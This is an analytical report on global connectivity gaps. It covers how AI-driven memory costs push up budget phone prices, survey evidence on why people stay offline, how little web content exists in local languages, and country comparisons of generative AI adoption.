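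The research firm Omdia warned in July that the cost of the memory in a phone priced under $100 would rise from about $14 to about $70 within a year, according to TechNews' *AI 帶動記憶體成本狂飆，百美元平價手機恐面臨絕版危機* (2026). If $14 was a fifth of the cost of all the phone's parts, the parts cost $70 before the increase and would cost $126 after it, which is more than the phone could sell for.

Manufacturers have fitted less memory, raised prices and stopped making some phones. Counterpoint expects shipments of phones under $99 to fall by 36% in 2026. In the United States, sales of phones under $100 fell by 64% in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *The memory crisis is killing off sub-$100 smartphones* (2026).

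IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. As recently as August, it had forecast 285 million. It expects the whole market to shrink by 314 million phones over the same two years, to 953 million, so shipments above $200 would rise slightly, from about 734 million to 773 million. Some of the fall in phones under $200 comes from price rises that move them out of that group. A phone that goes from $180 to $220 is still on sale, but a buyer with $180 can no longer afford it.

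IDC also expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 50%, from about $455 in 2025 to $682 in 2027. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that the average rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no other phone changes price. IDC expects the major brands to raise their prices by less, between 10 and 30%.

Phone sales are falling most in poorer regions. In February, IDC expected shipments to the Middle East and Africa to fall by 20.6% in 2026, according to Circuits Assembly's *Smartphone shipments to fall 13% in 2026 on memory shortage*. IDC now forecasts a further fall of 20.1% in 2027. If both forecasts are right, the region will receive 37% fewer smartphones in 2027 than in 2025. IDC expects shipments to Western Europe, where more people buy expensive phones or pay through their operator, to fall by only 4.5% in 2027.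 In Latin America, the market has fallen by 24% as buyers put off upgrades, according to Shabeer's *Latin America Smartphone Market Falls 24% as Rising Prices Reshape Consumer Demand* (2026).

A fall in phone shipments reduces internet use by a smaller amount, because most phones sold are replacements and an owner who keeps an old phone for another year stays online. People without a phone have no old one to keep using. They may also find fewer used phones for sale, because owners in richer places are keeping theirs for longer.

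By a rough calculation, the shortage would raise the price of a $54 handset by 44%, to $78, if components make up 60% of the price and rise by 74% while every other cost stays the same in dollars. For the poorest fifth in LMICs, the handset would go from costing 44% of a month's income to about 64%, and in Sub-Saharan Africa from 76% to about 110%. The real increase may be smaller, because many entry-level handsets are feature phones that need little memory.

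GSMA says the $30 and $20 prices are now out of reach. It had signed an agreement with African operators and manufacturers to test cheap 4G phones in six countries in 2026, with a target price of $40. But rising memory prices have made low prices harder to achieve, according to GSMA's *Pioneering affordable access in Africa*. The data centres that make AI cheaper to use are also making phones more expensive by pushing up the price of memory.

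Forecasters disagree about how long this will last. In February, when phones under $100 sold 171 million a year, IDC analysts Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called them "permanently uneconomical". IDC then expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027, but now expects little relief before the second half of 2028. It predicts that total phone shipments will fall by 12.6% in 2027, while Counterpoint expects a 6% fall. GeekRadar reports that TrendForce, another research firm, thinks prices for the older kinds of memory used in budget phones could start to fall during 2027, partly because phone makers are ordering less.

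The memory shortage is probably not permanent. The memory market has been through many shortages and gluts, and high prices give chip makers a reason to build more factories. But new factories take years to build, and data centres may buy much of what they produce. A shortage that lasts until 2028 would still make new phones unaffordable for two or three years for many of the people who were closest to buying their first one.

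## Literacy, digital skills and social position

Cheaper handsets would mainly help people who have no phone, but GSMA estimates that roughly 1 billion people, about a third of those in the usage gap, own a phone and don't go online with it. Some have a basic phone that can't open a web page, so they would also need to buy a new one. Others already have a phone that can use the internet.

### Phone owners who stay offline

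In Bangladesh, 66% of men and 48% of women own a phone that can use the internet, but only 42% of men and 26% of women use mobile internet, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025). Nearly all mobile internet users there own such a phone, so about two in five of the men who own one, and about half of the women, don't go online with it.

Most of these people have feature phones. Among Bangladeshi smartphone owners, 90% of men and 87% of women use mobile internet, compared with fewer than one in four people whose best phone is a feature phone.

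GSMA argues that getting internet-enabled phones to more women and rural people could be the most effective way to narrow the gaps in use. The figures for smartphone owners support this less than they appear to, because people who want to go online buy smartphones, while people who only want to make calls can buy a cheaper phone. If the second group had smartphones, far fewer than 90% of them might go online.

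A phone owner who wants to go online for the first time must first know that the phone can do so. Menus, passwords and text messages require some reading, though voice notes and videos require less. Buying a data bundle, installing an app and setting up an account are hard to learn without someone nearby to demonstrate. New users also have to tell real messages from scams. Few people will go to this trouble unless they expect to benefit.

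### The reasons non-users give

The best-known ranking of these obstacles comes from GSMA's consumer survey. In 2024 the polling firm Ipsos interviewed more than 17,100 adults for GSMA in 15 countries: eight in Africa (Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Tanzania and Uganda), five in Asia (Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and the Philippines), and two in Latin America (Guatemala and Mexico).

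Interviewers spoke to people at home in local languages, around 1,000 in most countries and 2,000 in India. They left out very remote and dangerous areas, which in Ethiopia hold 27% of the population.

The interviewers first asked people whether they knew that a phone could access the internet. If people knew this but had not used mobile internet in the past three months, the interviewers showed them 20 possible reasons for not using it. These people picked every reason that applied, then the most important ones, and finally the single most important.

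GSMA's ranking, which is based on the final answer, puts affordability first, literacy and digital skills second, and safety third. Cost was usually the main obstacle in Sub-Saharan Africa, while literacy and skills were the main obstacle in most of the Asian countries. Respondents cited illiteracy more often than other skill problems in eight of the 15 countries, and less often in three.

The table covers rural areas in seven of the countries. The second column shows the share of all rural non-users who did not know that a phone could access the internet, calculated from GSMA's figures for awareness and use. The other columns add up the "single most important" answers from non-users who did know.

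| Country | Did not know | Cost of handset or data | Reading or writing | Other skills | Safety | No use for it, or not in own language | Family disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 31% | 58% | 8% | 9% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| Tanzania | 30% | 62% | 3% | 11% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Nigeria | 31% | 35% | 27% | 10% | 13% | 4% | 3% |
| Bangladesh | 29% | 15% | 24% | 13% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
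| India | 62% | 17% | 20% | 8% | 21% | 7% | 3% |
| Pakistan | 26% | 15% | 31% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 14% |
| Philippines | 61% | 8% | 4% | 13% | 51% | 7% | 1% |

Some of these percentages are based on very few people. Between 35 and 366 rural non-users answered in each country. A result of 30% has a margin of error of about 7 points with 150 answers and about 15 points with 35. The large differences between Kenya and Pakistan are real, but many of the small differences may not be.

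Only 7 to 9% of rural non-users in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh gave the price of a handset as their main reason, compared with more than half in Kenya and Tanzania. Yet handsets are, on average, no more affordable in South Asia than in Sub-Saharan Africa. Perhaps many South Asian non-users can neither afford a phone nor read, and consider their inability to read the bigger problem.

### People who do not know about mobile internet

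GSMA asked only people who knew about mobile internet why they did not use it. In rural India, 33% of adults did not know about it, 20% knew but did not use it, and 47% used it. The ranking of reasons for rural India therefore covers fewer than four in ten of the people offline there.

*A Demand-Side View of Mobile Internet Adoption in the Global South* (Chen, 2021), a World Bank paper, used household surveys that research groups ran in 22 countries in 2017 and 2018. When people who did not use the internet were asked for their main reason, 58.9% said they did not know what it was, 10.1% said they did not know how to use it, and 11.5% said they lacked a device.

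Chen's data are old, and awareness of mobile internet has risen since. But GSMA finds that awareness grew much more slowly after 2019 and often stalls once it reaches 70 to 80% of people. In 2024, 48% of rural adults in Rwanda and 45% in Ethiopia still did not know about mobile internet.

An information campaign would probably bring only some of these people online. Many are likely to be poor, with little schooling, and couldn't afford a phone even if they knew about the internet. Lack of awareness can also result from not having a phone, since people have little reason to learn what a device does if they never expect to own one.

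### Why stated reasons can mislead

People often face several obstacles at once, but the ranking counts only one for each person, so it cannot show how much the effect of one programme depends on another. Suppose that, of 100 non-users, 50 give cost as their main reason and 50 give not being able to read. If 30 of the first group also can't read, free phones alone would bring at most 20 people online. If 25 of the second group also can't afford a phone, literacy classes alone would bring at most 25. Doing both could bring all 100 online.

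GSMA has some evidence that these reasons overlap. Few people choose lack of relevance as their main reason, but many include it when they can name several. Relevance also affects answers about cost, because people who think a phone would be useless to them will consider almost any price too high.

GSMA's ranking of barriers also depends on how it groups answers. It adds up five answers about safety but only two about cost, which in rural India puts safety (21%) above affordability (17%). If GSMA ranked the 20 answers separately, difficulty with reading would come first at 20%, the price of data second at 10% and fear of scams third at 8%.

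Some reasons are also easier to admit than others. A woman interviewed at home may say that phones are expensive rather than that her husband won't let her have one, and some people are too embarrassed to say they can't read. A ranking that puts cost first suits GSMA's members, though the survey records many answers unrelated to price.

GSMA also asked mobile internet users what stops them from using it more, and they reported different obstacles from non-users. Safety came first in towns and second in rural areas, and people worried most about scams, fraud and the security of their information. Data costs mattered more than handset costs in most countries. Few users mentioned digital skills, but people who found the skills too difficult may never have become users, so this doesn't show that going online teaches people the skills they lack.

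Users in Mexico and the Philippines, the two countries in the survey with the highest use, were the most likely to rank safety as their top concern. GSMA attributes this to threats becoming more common and better known as more people go online. Another possible explanation is that cost stops fewer people in these countries, so other worries rank higher. Both may be true, and either implies that safety concerns will become more common as phones get cheaper.

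### Women and control of the phone

In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women and 595 million men did not use mobile internet in 2025, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* puts use at 65% of women and 74% of men. Women were therefore 12% less likely than men to be online, which is GSMA's usual measure, and about 35% more likely to be offline.

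The gender gap in mobile internet use has narrowed most in South Asia. *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (Catalfamo, 2026) reports that women there were 66% less likely than men to use mobile internet in 2017 and 25% less likely in 2025, as the share of women online rose from 17% to 51%. In Sub-Saharan Africa the gap fell from 36% to 26%, but the population grew so fast that the number of women offline still rose from 211 million to 226 million.

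These figures count anyone who has used mobile internet on any phone in the past three months, including a borrowed one. GSMA reports that in Pakistan, 35% of the women who use mobile internet rely on someone else's phone, compared with 6% of the men. In India the figures are 18% and 7%.

The gender gap in mobile internet use is wider when people who borrow a phone are not counted as users. In Pakistan, 60% of men and 45% of women used mobile internet in 2024, a gap of 25% relative to the men's rate. About 56% of men and 29% of women used it and had their own internet-enabled phone, so by this measure the gap was 48%. In India, the gap grows from 33% to about 41% when borrowers are left out.

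Women who borrow a phone can use it only when its owner lets them, and the owner may see what they read or write. Among Pakistani women, 91% of those who own an internet-enabled phone use the internet every day, compared with 54% of those who only use someone else's. Some of this difference may arise because women who are keener to go online are more likely to get a phone.

Relatives can also object to any use at all. In rural Pakistan, 14% of non-users who knew about mobile internet gave family disapproval as their main reason, almost as many as cited the cost of a handset or data. A cheaper phone would not help these people and might go to a man in the household instead.

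### Age, residence, schooling and disability

Worldwide, 86% of people aged 15 to 24 use the internet in 2026, compared with 74% of everyone else, according to ITU. GSMA reports that rural adults in low- and middle-income countries were 25% less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet in 2024, and 48% less likely in Sub-Saharan Africa.

In Chen's surveys, mobile internet users had an average of 12 years of schooling and non-users about six. More than half of the non-users had not finished primary school. Users also had more than twice the income of non-users ($303 a month compared with $124) and were seven or eight years younger on average.

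People with disabilities are among those most likely to name literacy and digital skills as their main obstacle, according to GSMA. The type of phone can also matter a great deal to them. For example, a smartphone can read the screen aloud to a blind person, but most of the cheapest phones cannot.

### What remains after income and schooling

These groups overlap, because rural people are poorer on average and older people spent fewer years at school. Chen used a statistical model to separate the effects, comparing people who differed in one respect but were alike in the others the surveys measured. The table shows the estimated difference in the chance of using mobile internet.

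| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| 12 to 16 years of schooling, compared with none | +54 points |
| 6 to 12 years of schooling, compared with none | +35 points |
| Electricity at home, compared with none | +14 points |
| Urban, compared with rural | +8 points |
| Living within 3G coverage, compared with outside it | +4 points |
| Twice the income | +3 points |
| Women, compared with men | −3 points |
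| Aged 30 to 60, compared with 15 to 30 | −15 points |
| Over 60, compared with 15 to 30 | −28 points |

Schooling and age make far more difference than income in these results, but this doesn't prove that another year of school would bring someone online. Parents who keep a child in school may also be more likely to buy a phone early, and educated people more often have jobs that require one. Chen counts only people who own an internet-enabled phone as users, so the estimates combine obstacles to buying a phone with obstacles to using it.

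The model also includes how many of a person's five closest friends use social media. People with five such friends were 63 percentage points more likely to use mobile internet than people with none. This fits the network effects seen in Rwanda, but the figure probably exaggerates them, since friends tend to be alike. Including friends may also make the other estimates too small. If a woman's friends are offline because their families object, the estimate for friends will include part of the effect of those objections.

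GSMA's *Does just being a woman reduce the likelihood of using mobile* used surveys from 31 countries between 2017 and 2019 and found that women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to use mobile internet, after adjusting for education, income, literacy, employment and other factors. Before adjustment, the gap across LMICs in 2017 was about 14 points, according to Catalfamo. These factors therefore seem to explain a little over half of the gap, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same countries and years.

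GSMA attributes the remaining 6 points solely to gender, and suggests that discrimination and social norms may be the cause. The analysis cannot establish that gender alone is responsible, since men and women may also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as free time. But adjusting for schooling also hides some discrimination. A girl whose parents took her out of school at ten is offline partly because she is a girl, but in the analysis this is counted as an effect of her education.

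Neither study found a remaining gap between men and women in Latin America. In Chen's results, the gap was largest in Asia, at about 4 points. The lack of a gap in Latin America suggests that local customs are a large part of the cause, because a gap caused by women simply being less interested in the internet should appear everywhere.

### Whether training brings people online

GSMA offers free lessons in basic internet skills, which trainers have used to teach more than 80 million people in over 40 countries. This figure does not measure how many people went online because of the lessons, since some trainees probably already used the internet and others would have started anyway. Measuring the effect of the training would require a comparison with similar people who did not get it.

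The barrier survey gives a rough upper limit on what a short course could achieve. In rural Pakistan, 39% of adults know about mobile internet but don't use it, and 9% of this group gave a skill other than reading as their main obstacle. If a course solved that problem completely and nothing else stood in the way, use would rise by 3 or 4 percentage points. Across the seven countries in the table of reasons, the same calculation gives about 2 to 7 points.

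Teaching people to read could achieve more, adding as much as 12 points in rural Pakistan and 13 or 14 in rural Nigeria, but it takes much longer than a lesson on opening an app. A course could also reach people who don't yet know about mobile internet, whom these estimates leave out.

Randomised trials show that phones can help adults learn. In *Can Mobile Phones Improve Learning?* (2012), Aker, Ksoll and Lybbert studied adult education classes in 113 villages in Niger. In randomly chosen villages, students also learned to use a simple mobile phone. Their test scores were 0.19 to 0.25 standard deviations higher than those of students in ordinary classes, a modest gain. But the trial involved phones for calls and texts, so it does not show whether the students would have gone online.

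Teaching people to judge what they see online may be harder. In a trial with 1,224 people in India during the 2019 election, the political scientist Sumitra Badrinathan tested an hour of face-to-face training in spotting false information. On average, the training did not significantly improve people's ability to spot it. A longer course might work, but this result casts doubt on whether a single lesson would protect new users from scams.

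Neither trial measured whether training gets non-users to start using the technology. The case for using digital skills courses to close the usage gap therefore depends mostly on what non-users say is stopping them, and that evidence has problems.

### Non-users in rich countries

ITU estimates that only 7% of people in high-income countries are offline, and that includes very young children. Almost everyone there has a signal and most people can afford a phone, so the adults who stay offline show which obstacles remain when networks and prices matter less.

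Most American adults who did not use the internet in 2021 were 65 or over. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found that year that 7% of all American adults were offline, compared with 25% of those aged 65 and over. This age group was about a fifth of the adult population, so it made up roughly three-quarters of those offline.

In 2013, when 15% of American adults were offline, Pew asked them for their main reason for not using the internet. 34% said it was not relevant to them, 32% found it too difficult or had worries such as hackers and spam, 19% cited cost, and 7% said they could not get a connection. The people who have come online since then were probably the easiest to persuade, so lack of interest may be even more common among those still offline.

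In GSMA's survey, by contrast, only 2 to 9% of non-users in the seven rural areas gave lack of relevance or of content in their own language as their main reason. This doesn't necessarily mean that people in poor countries are more interested in the internet. Many can't afford a phone or can't read, so they may never consider whether the internet is worth the trouble.

People may also say they are "not interested" out of politeness when they find a technology too difficult. A retired person who can still bank at a branch and ask a daughter to book tickets has little reason to struggle with a new device. If the branch closes, the same person may become interested but still lack the skills.

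Age also helps to explain why American internet use rose so slowly after it passed 50%. People who start using the internet in middle age mostly keep using it after they retire. The share of older people online therefore rises even if nobody over 70 learns to use the internet, but this takes decades.

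## Language and useful content

Older Americans who stay offline could read what is online, but in many countries, someone who reads well and owns a suitable phone would find very little online in the language spoken at home. Language is a separate obstacle from illiteracy. A farmer in Burundi who reads Rundi fluently may be unable to follow a phone menu in French, and a literacy class in Rundi would not help.

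### Scripts, keyboards and menus

Before a phone can work in a language, Unicode, the international standard for digital text, must give each of the language's letters a code. The phone then needs a font to draw the letters, a keyboard to type them and menus in the language. Each app also needs its own translation. Unicode has dealt with perhaps 750 languages so far, according to *La Toile désertique des langues autochtones, vernaculaires, locales ou minoritaires* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet that campaigns for more content in small languages. The world has about 7,000 languages. Many of the rest use the Latin alphabet, so people can type them on an English keyboard, though the spelling corrector often hinders them.

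People can use a phone with menus in a foreign language by memorising the icons or asking a relative to set it up, but missing content is harder to work around.

### The languages of the web and of its users

Estimates of how much of the web is in each language differ widely. In the table, the first two columns of figures are estimates for July 2025 from OBDILCI's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025), with a margin of error of ±20%. They include second-language speakers. The last column gives August 2026 figures from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

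| Language | Internet users | Web content (OBDILCI) | Websites (W3Techs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5% | 20.1% | 49.5% |
| Chinese | 17.6% | 19.0% | 1.3% |
| Spanish | 6.6% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Arabic | 4.4% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Hindi | 4.3% | 3.8% | not listed |
| German | 1.8% | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| Japanese | 1.6% | 2.2% | 4.9% |

Much of the disagreement about English's share of the web comes from multilingual sites. A hotel-booking site with English, French and Spanish versions may count only as an English site. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) reports that a third of the million most visited sites are multilingual, with seven languages each on average, which works out at about three versions per site across the whole million. OBDILCI's *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026) counted versions instead of sites and found that English had 22% of the total. Counting versions is also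 flawed, because seven translations of one shop's catalogue offer readers much less than seven original sites.

OBDILCI estimates its figures for the whole web with a model that assumes content in a language tends to follow the number of its speakers online. The close match between users and content in the table therefore partly results from that assumption. The model gives Hindi 3.8% of the whole web, but when OBDILCI counted the sites under India's own domain, .in, Hindi had only 3.8% of the language versions there. Unless most Hindi pages are on .com and similar addresses, the model probably greatly overstates Hindi's share.

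English appears on 92% of .in sites, Hindi on 5% and Tamil on 1%. No other Indian language reaches 1%. The next table shows OBDILCI's counts under other national domains.

| Place | Language | People who speak it | Sites with a version in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curaçao | Papiamento | 92% | 18% |
| Haiti | Haitian Creole | 95% | 8% |
| Madagascar | Malagasy | 58% | 8% |
| Burundi | Rundi | 98% | 0.6% |
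| Paraguay | Guarani | 88% | 0.3% |
| Bolivia | Aymara | 14% | none |

About 80% of Haitians understand only Creole, so more than nine in ten of the sites under their country's domain are closed to them.

These counts understate what people can find in their own language. They leave out local businesses on .com addresses and include foreign sites unrelated to the place. Under .africa, a domain meant for the whole continent, Vietnamese appears on more sites than Swahili because some addresses redirect to international gambling sites. The counts also miss videos, social media posts and voice messages, which may be most of what a new user wants. But these flaws would have to be very large to explain why fewer than one site in 300 uses a language that 88% of Paraguayans speak.

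### Why few users attract little content

Adding a language to a website pays if

extra visitors × value of each visitor ≥ cost of the new version

Suppose a website's local-language version costs $1,000 a year to maintain and each extra visitor is worth 5 cents. The version needs 20,000 extra visitors a year to cover its cost. If the language has 2 million speakers and 10% of them are online, one in ten of those 200,000 internet users would have to visit. But if 80% of them already read the site in English, only 40,000 could be extra visitors, and half of those would have to visit.

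The first people to go online are usually the better educated, who are also the most likely to know English, French or another widely used language. Publishers therefore see little demand for content in the local language, and people who speak only that language have little reason to go online. More content would bring more of these speakers online, which would in turn attract more content, but neither increase happens first.

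Cheaper translation should weaken this loop. OBDILCI estimates that the cost of running a site in several languages has fallen about tenfold. Yet only 6.5% of .in sites offer more than one language, so cost can't be the only obstacle. Some publishers may never have considered a local-language version or think English looks more professional.

Small languages can be widely used online with enough support. In Andorra, where Catalan is the official language, 37% of people speak it and 62% of sites have a Catalan version. Basque appears on 94% of sites under .eus, but that domain exists for the Basque-speaking community, so its sites are not a random sample. Andorra and the Basque Country are also rich and well connected.

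### Services that people can speak to

People can use voice services without reading or knowing a foreign language. In the simplest kind, a caller dials a number, hears a recording in the local language and presses a key to choose a topic or record a question. This works on any phone, without mobile data.

The economists Shawn Cole and Nilesh Fernando spent two years testing a phone advice line in the local language with cotton farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat. Farmers with access used it, trusted it and bought more of the inputs it recommended. The trial is good evidence that people will use a spoken service in their own language if it tells them something useful. But it did not compare languages, and because calling an advice line is not internet use, it doesn't show that such services bring people online.

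The case that more local content would close much of the usage gap is weak. Few non-users in GSMA's survey named a lack of it as their main obstacle, though many had other problems to solve first. Language may matter more for what people do once they are online. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites research showing that a lack of content in their main language limited what Egypt's early internet users did online. In six European countries, 59% of web users prefer content in their favourite language, usually their native one, according to the European Commission's *Embracing linguistic diversity in the digital age* (2025).

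A chatbot could in principle remove the need for local content, because it can write an answer in a language in which no website covers the subject. But it can do so only if the model behind it works well in that language.

### AI use where the main language has little text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use AI less in countries where such a language dominates. All five researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI.

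The study sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, using a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. English, Japanese and Russian count as high-resource; Korean, Thai and Hindi as mid-resource; and Chichewa and Guarani as low-resource. The study then gave each country the label of its dominant language, which OpenAI's GPT-5 picked from the country's languages in the CIA World Factbook.

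The figures for AI use cover 147 economies and come from Microsoft's telemetry, the usage data that its products send back. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the company estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI by adjusting these data for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems.

In 2025, that share was 9.9% in countries with a low-resource language and 21.3% in the others. Most of this 11.4-point gap has little to do with language, since the low-resource countries are also much poorer. When Misra and colleagues gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource group in income per head, electricity, internet access and age structure, the gap shrank to 2.1 percentage points.

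The study describes this as a shortfall of about 20%, because 2.1 points is 21% of the group's actual rate of 10%. Measured against the 12.1% the model predicts without the language barrier, the shortfall is 17%. Language accounts for less than a fifth of the raw gap, and the controls account for the rest.

The 2.1-point gap is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points. Three other methods gave gaps of 1.7, 1.9 and 2.3 points, and the intervals for two of them just include zero. Few countries with a better-resourced language are as poor and poorly connected as those in the low-resource group, so after weighting, the comparison group held only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries.

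### What a comparison of countries can miss

The controls don't include schooling, which made far more difference to internet use than income did in Chen's surveys. If countries with low-resource languages also have less schooling than others at the same income, part of the 2.1 points is due to schooling. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that low literacy can keep people from using AI even where the official language has plenty of text.

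Labelling each country by a single language probably makes the gap in AI use look too small. The study puts Benin and the Democratic Republic of Congo in the high-resource group but Côte d'Ivoire in the low-resource group, although French is the official language of all three and many people in each speak another language at home. If language does reduce AI use, including countries like Benin lowers the high-resource group's measured use. The study found similar or larger gaps when it classified countries in other ways.

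Many people also speak a second language well enough to use AI in it. A Kenyan student, for example, may use a chatbot only in English, so the quality of its Swahili may not affect them. The regression uses national averages, so it can't separate people who have this option from people who don't.

Controlling for internet access may hide part of the effect of language. If some people stay offline because they find nothing in their own language, they don't use AI either, but in the regression this appears as an effect of low internet access. Microsoft also uses internet access to estimate AI use, so the link between internet access and estimated AI use is partly a product of the method.

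Data from Microsoft alone are a risky basis for comparing rich and poor countries. The company presumably knows most about people who use its own software, but most people in poor countries go online on phones that run other companies' systems. An error in the adjustment for phones would therefore affect poor countries most, and they make up much of the low-resource group.

Language probably reduces AI use, since all four methods show a reduction and there is an obvious reason for one. The size of the effect is much less certain than the 20% figure makes it seem.

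### Why models do worse in some languages

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the web. If the collection has little text in a language, the model has fewer examples of its grammar to learn from and fewer facts about the places where people speak it. Some knowledge carries over between languages, so a model that learned from English text how malaria spreads can often explain it in Swahili.

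Software can translate a question into English and the answer back, so Misra and colleagues overstate the case when they call better training data "the only solution". But good translation needs some text in the language too.

Models also process text in fragments called tokens, which usually come from the letter sequences most common in the training data. A common English word may be a single token, while a word in a low-resource language may need several. If a sentence takes 12 tokens in English and 36 in another language, a developer who pays by the token, such as a local firm building a farming adviser, pays three times as much to process it in that language. People who use free chatbots don't pay this cost directly. The model also takes longer to generate the sentence, and long conversations reach the model's limit on text length sooner.

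Daepp and Slaughter report average scores for 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a test with the same difficult questions in many languages. The models averaged 64.6% in 12 languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in 12 languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in five African languages.

They also examined nearly 690,000 conversations that about 55,000 regular users had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in 2024. People in Africa and Asia used English more than would be expected from the number of English speakers, while people in Europe and the Americas used it less. Languages in which models scored below about 65% were rare in the conversations, typically used less than a hundredth as much as English. Users may have switched to English because the chatbot worked badly in their own language. But early users in poor countries were probably better educated than other people there, and many were doing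 schoolwork, which is often in English.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the gap between English and Japanese scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 20 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo (70% and 50%) to 9 with GPT-4o (89% and 80%). The gap narrowed partly because differences in points shrink as scores approach 100%. Errors were 1.7 times as common in Japanese as in English with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 1.8 times with GPT-4o. GPT-5 has since closed the gap on a harder version of the test, scoring 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

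The gap has therefore closed, at least on this test, for a language with plenty of text, but it is less clear how far it has closed for languages with little. Microsoft also points to higher scores on MMMLU, which covers 14 languages including Swahili and Yoruba, but most of the 14 are large, so the average could rise a lot even if Yoruba stayed far behind. The 41.3% for African languages is probably out of date too, since it comes from a benchmark published in 2025.

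### South Korea, Japan and Thailand

Microsoft suggests that better support for Asian languages is one reason AI use has grown so fast in Asia. Its three main examples are South Korea, Japan and Thailand. The table compares them with two English-speaking countries, where this explanation can't apply. Percentage growth tends to be higher in countries that start from a low level, so the last column compares the slopes of logistic curves with a ceiling of 100%, with the American slope set at 1. The starting figures for Japan and Thailand are their latest rates divided by Microsoft's growth figures.

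| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Rise in points | Growth | Relative slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 11.2 | 43% | 2.1 |
| Japan | 16.8% | 22.5% | 5.7 | 34% | 1.5 |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 12.4% | 3.3 | 36% | 1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 42.2% | 5.8 | 16% | 1.0 |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 19% | 1.0 |

By this measure, use grew faster in all three Asian countries than in the English-speaking ones, though only South Korea's lead is large. It kept growing in the second quarter of 2026, reaching 40.6% in South Korea and 24.7% in Japan, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and 13.4% in Thailand, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026).

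The best evidence for the role of language comes from South Korea. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16 out of 100, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). With that improvement, chatbots that were little use to a student could become very useful.

But Microsoft also credits government policy and a craze for AI-generated pictures. The government set up a national AI strategy committee and passed an AI law. In April 2025, millions of Koreans tried ChatGPT for the first time to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, which the model could do with very little skill in Korean. All of this happened within a few months, so the growth figures can't show how much each cause contributed.

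The timing fits less well in Japan. Most of the improvement in Japanese on MMLU came by August 2024, and GPT-5's Japanese caught up with its English on the harder test in August 2025, but Japanese use grew fastest in the first quarter of 2026. People may take months to notice that a tool has improved, or they may have started using AI for another reason. AI use also grew by about 25% in Russia and El Salvador, whose main languages models already handled well.

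Better language support probably helped in South Korea and Japan. Microsoft's examples provide much less evidence about low-resource languages, because Misra and colleagues class Japanese as high-resource and Korean and Thai as mid-resource. As a better test, Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of an improved model as a natural experiment. If a new model were much better than the previous one in Yoruba but hardly better in Amharic, AI use should grow faster among Yoruba speakers. A worldwide craze for making pictures would affect both groups, so it could not explain the difference.

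## How the adoption of AI compares so far

The usage data in Microsoft's language study are also the widest record of AI adoption, because comparable surveys are scarce outside a few rich countries. By this measure, in the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code on request.

### Microsoft's estimates since early 2025

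Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of rich industrial countries, including Japan, South Korea and Israel, and a Global South of developing countries. In the table, the figures for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from Microsoft, and those for the second quarter come from อินโฟเควสท์.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Difference | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
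| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

In January 2026 Microsoft described a widening divide, with AI use growing nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South. The share of people using AI rose by 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South, but relative to its starting level, each share grew by about 8%. The ratio between them has hardly changed over the whole period. The figures also imply that about two-thirds of AI users live in the South, because almost four-fifths of the world's working-age people do.

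The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of AI use of any country, but press reports differ on the figure for the second quarter. IT之家 gives 70.1%, while อินโฟเควสท์ and the Emirati newspaper البيان, in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), give 73.3%. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because Microsoft had already published 70.1% as the first-quarter rate. Singapore came second with 64.3%, and Ireland, France and Norway were each just under 50%. The United States came 21st with 33.0%, although it leads in developing the most advanced models.

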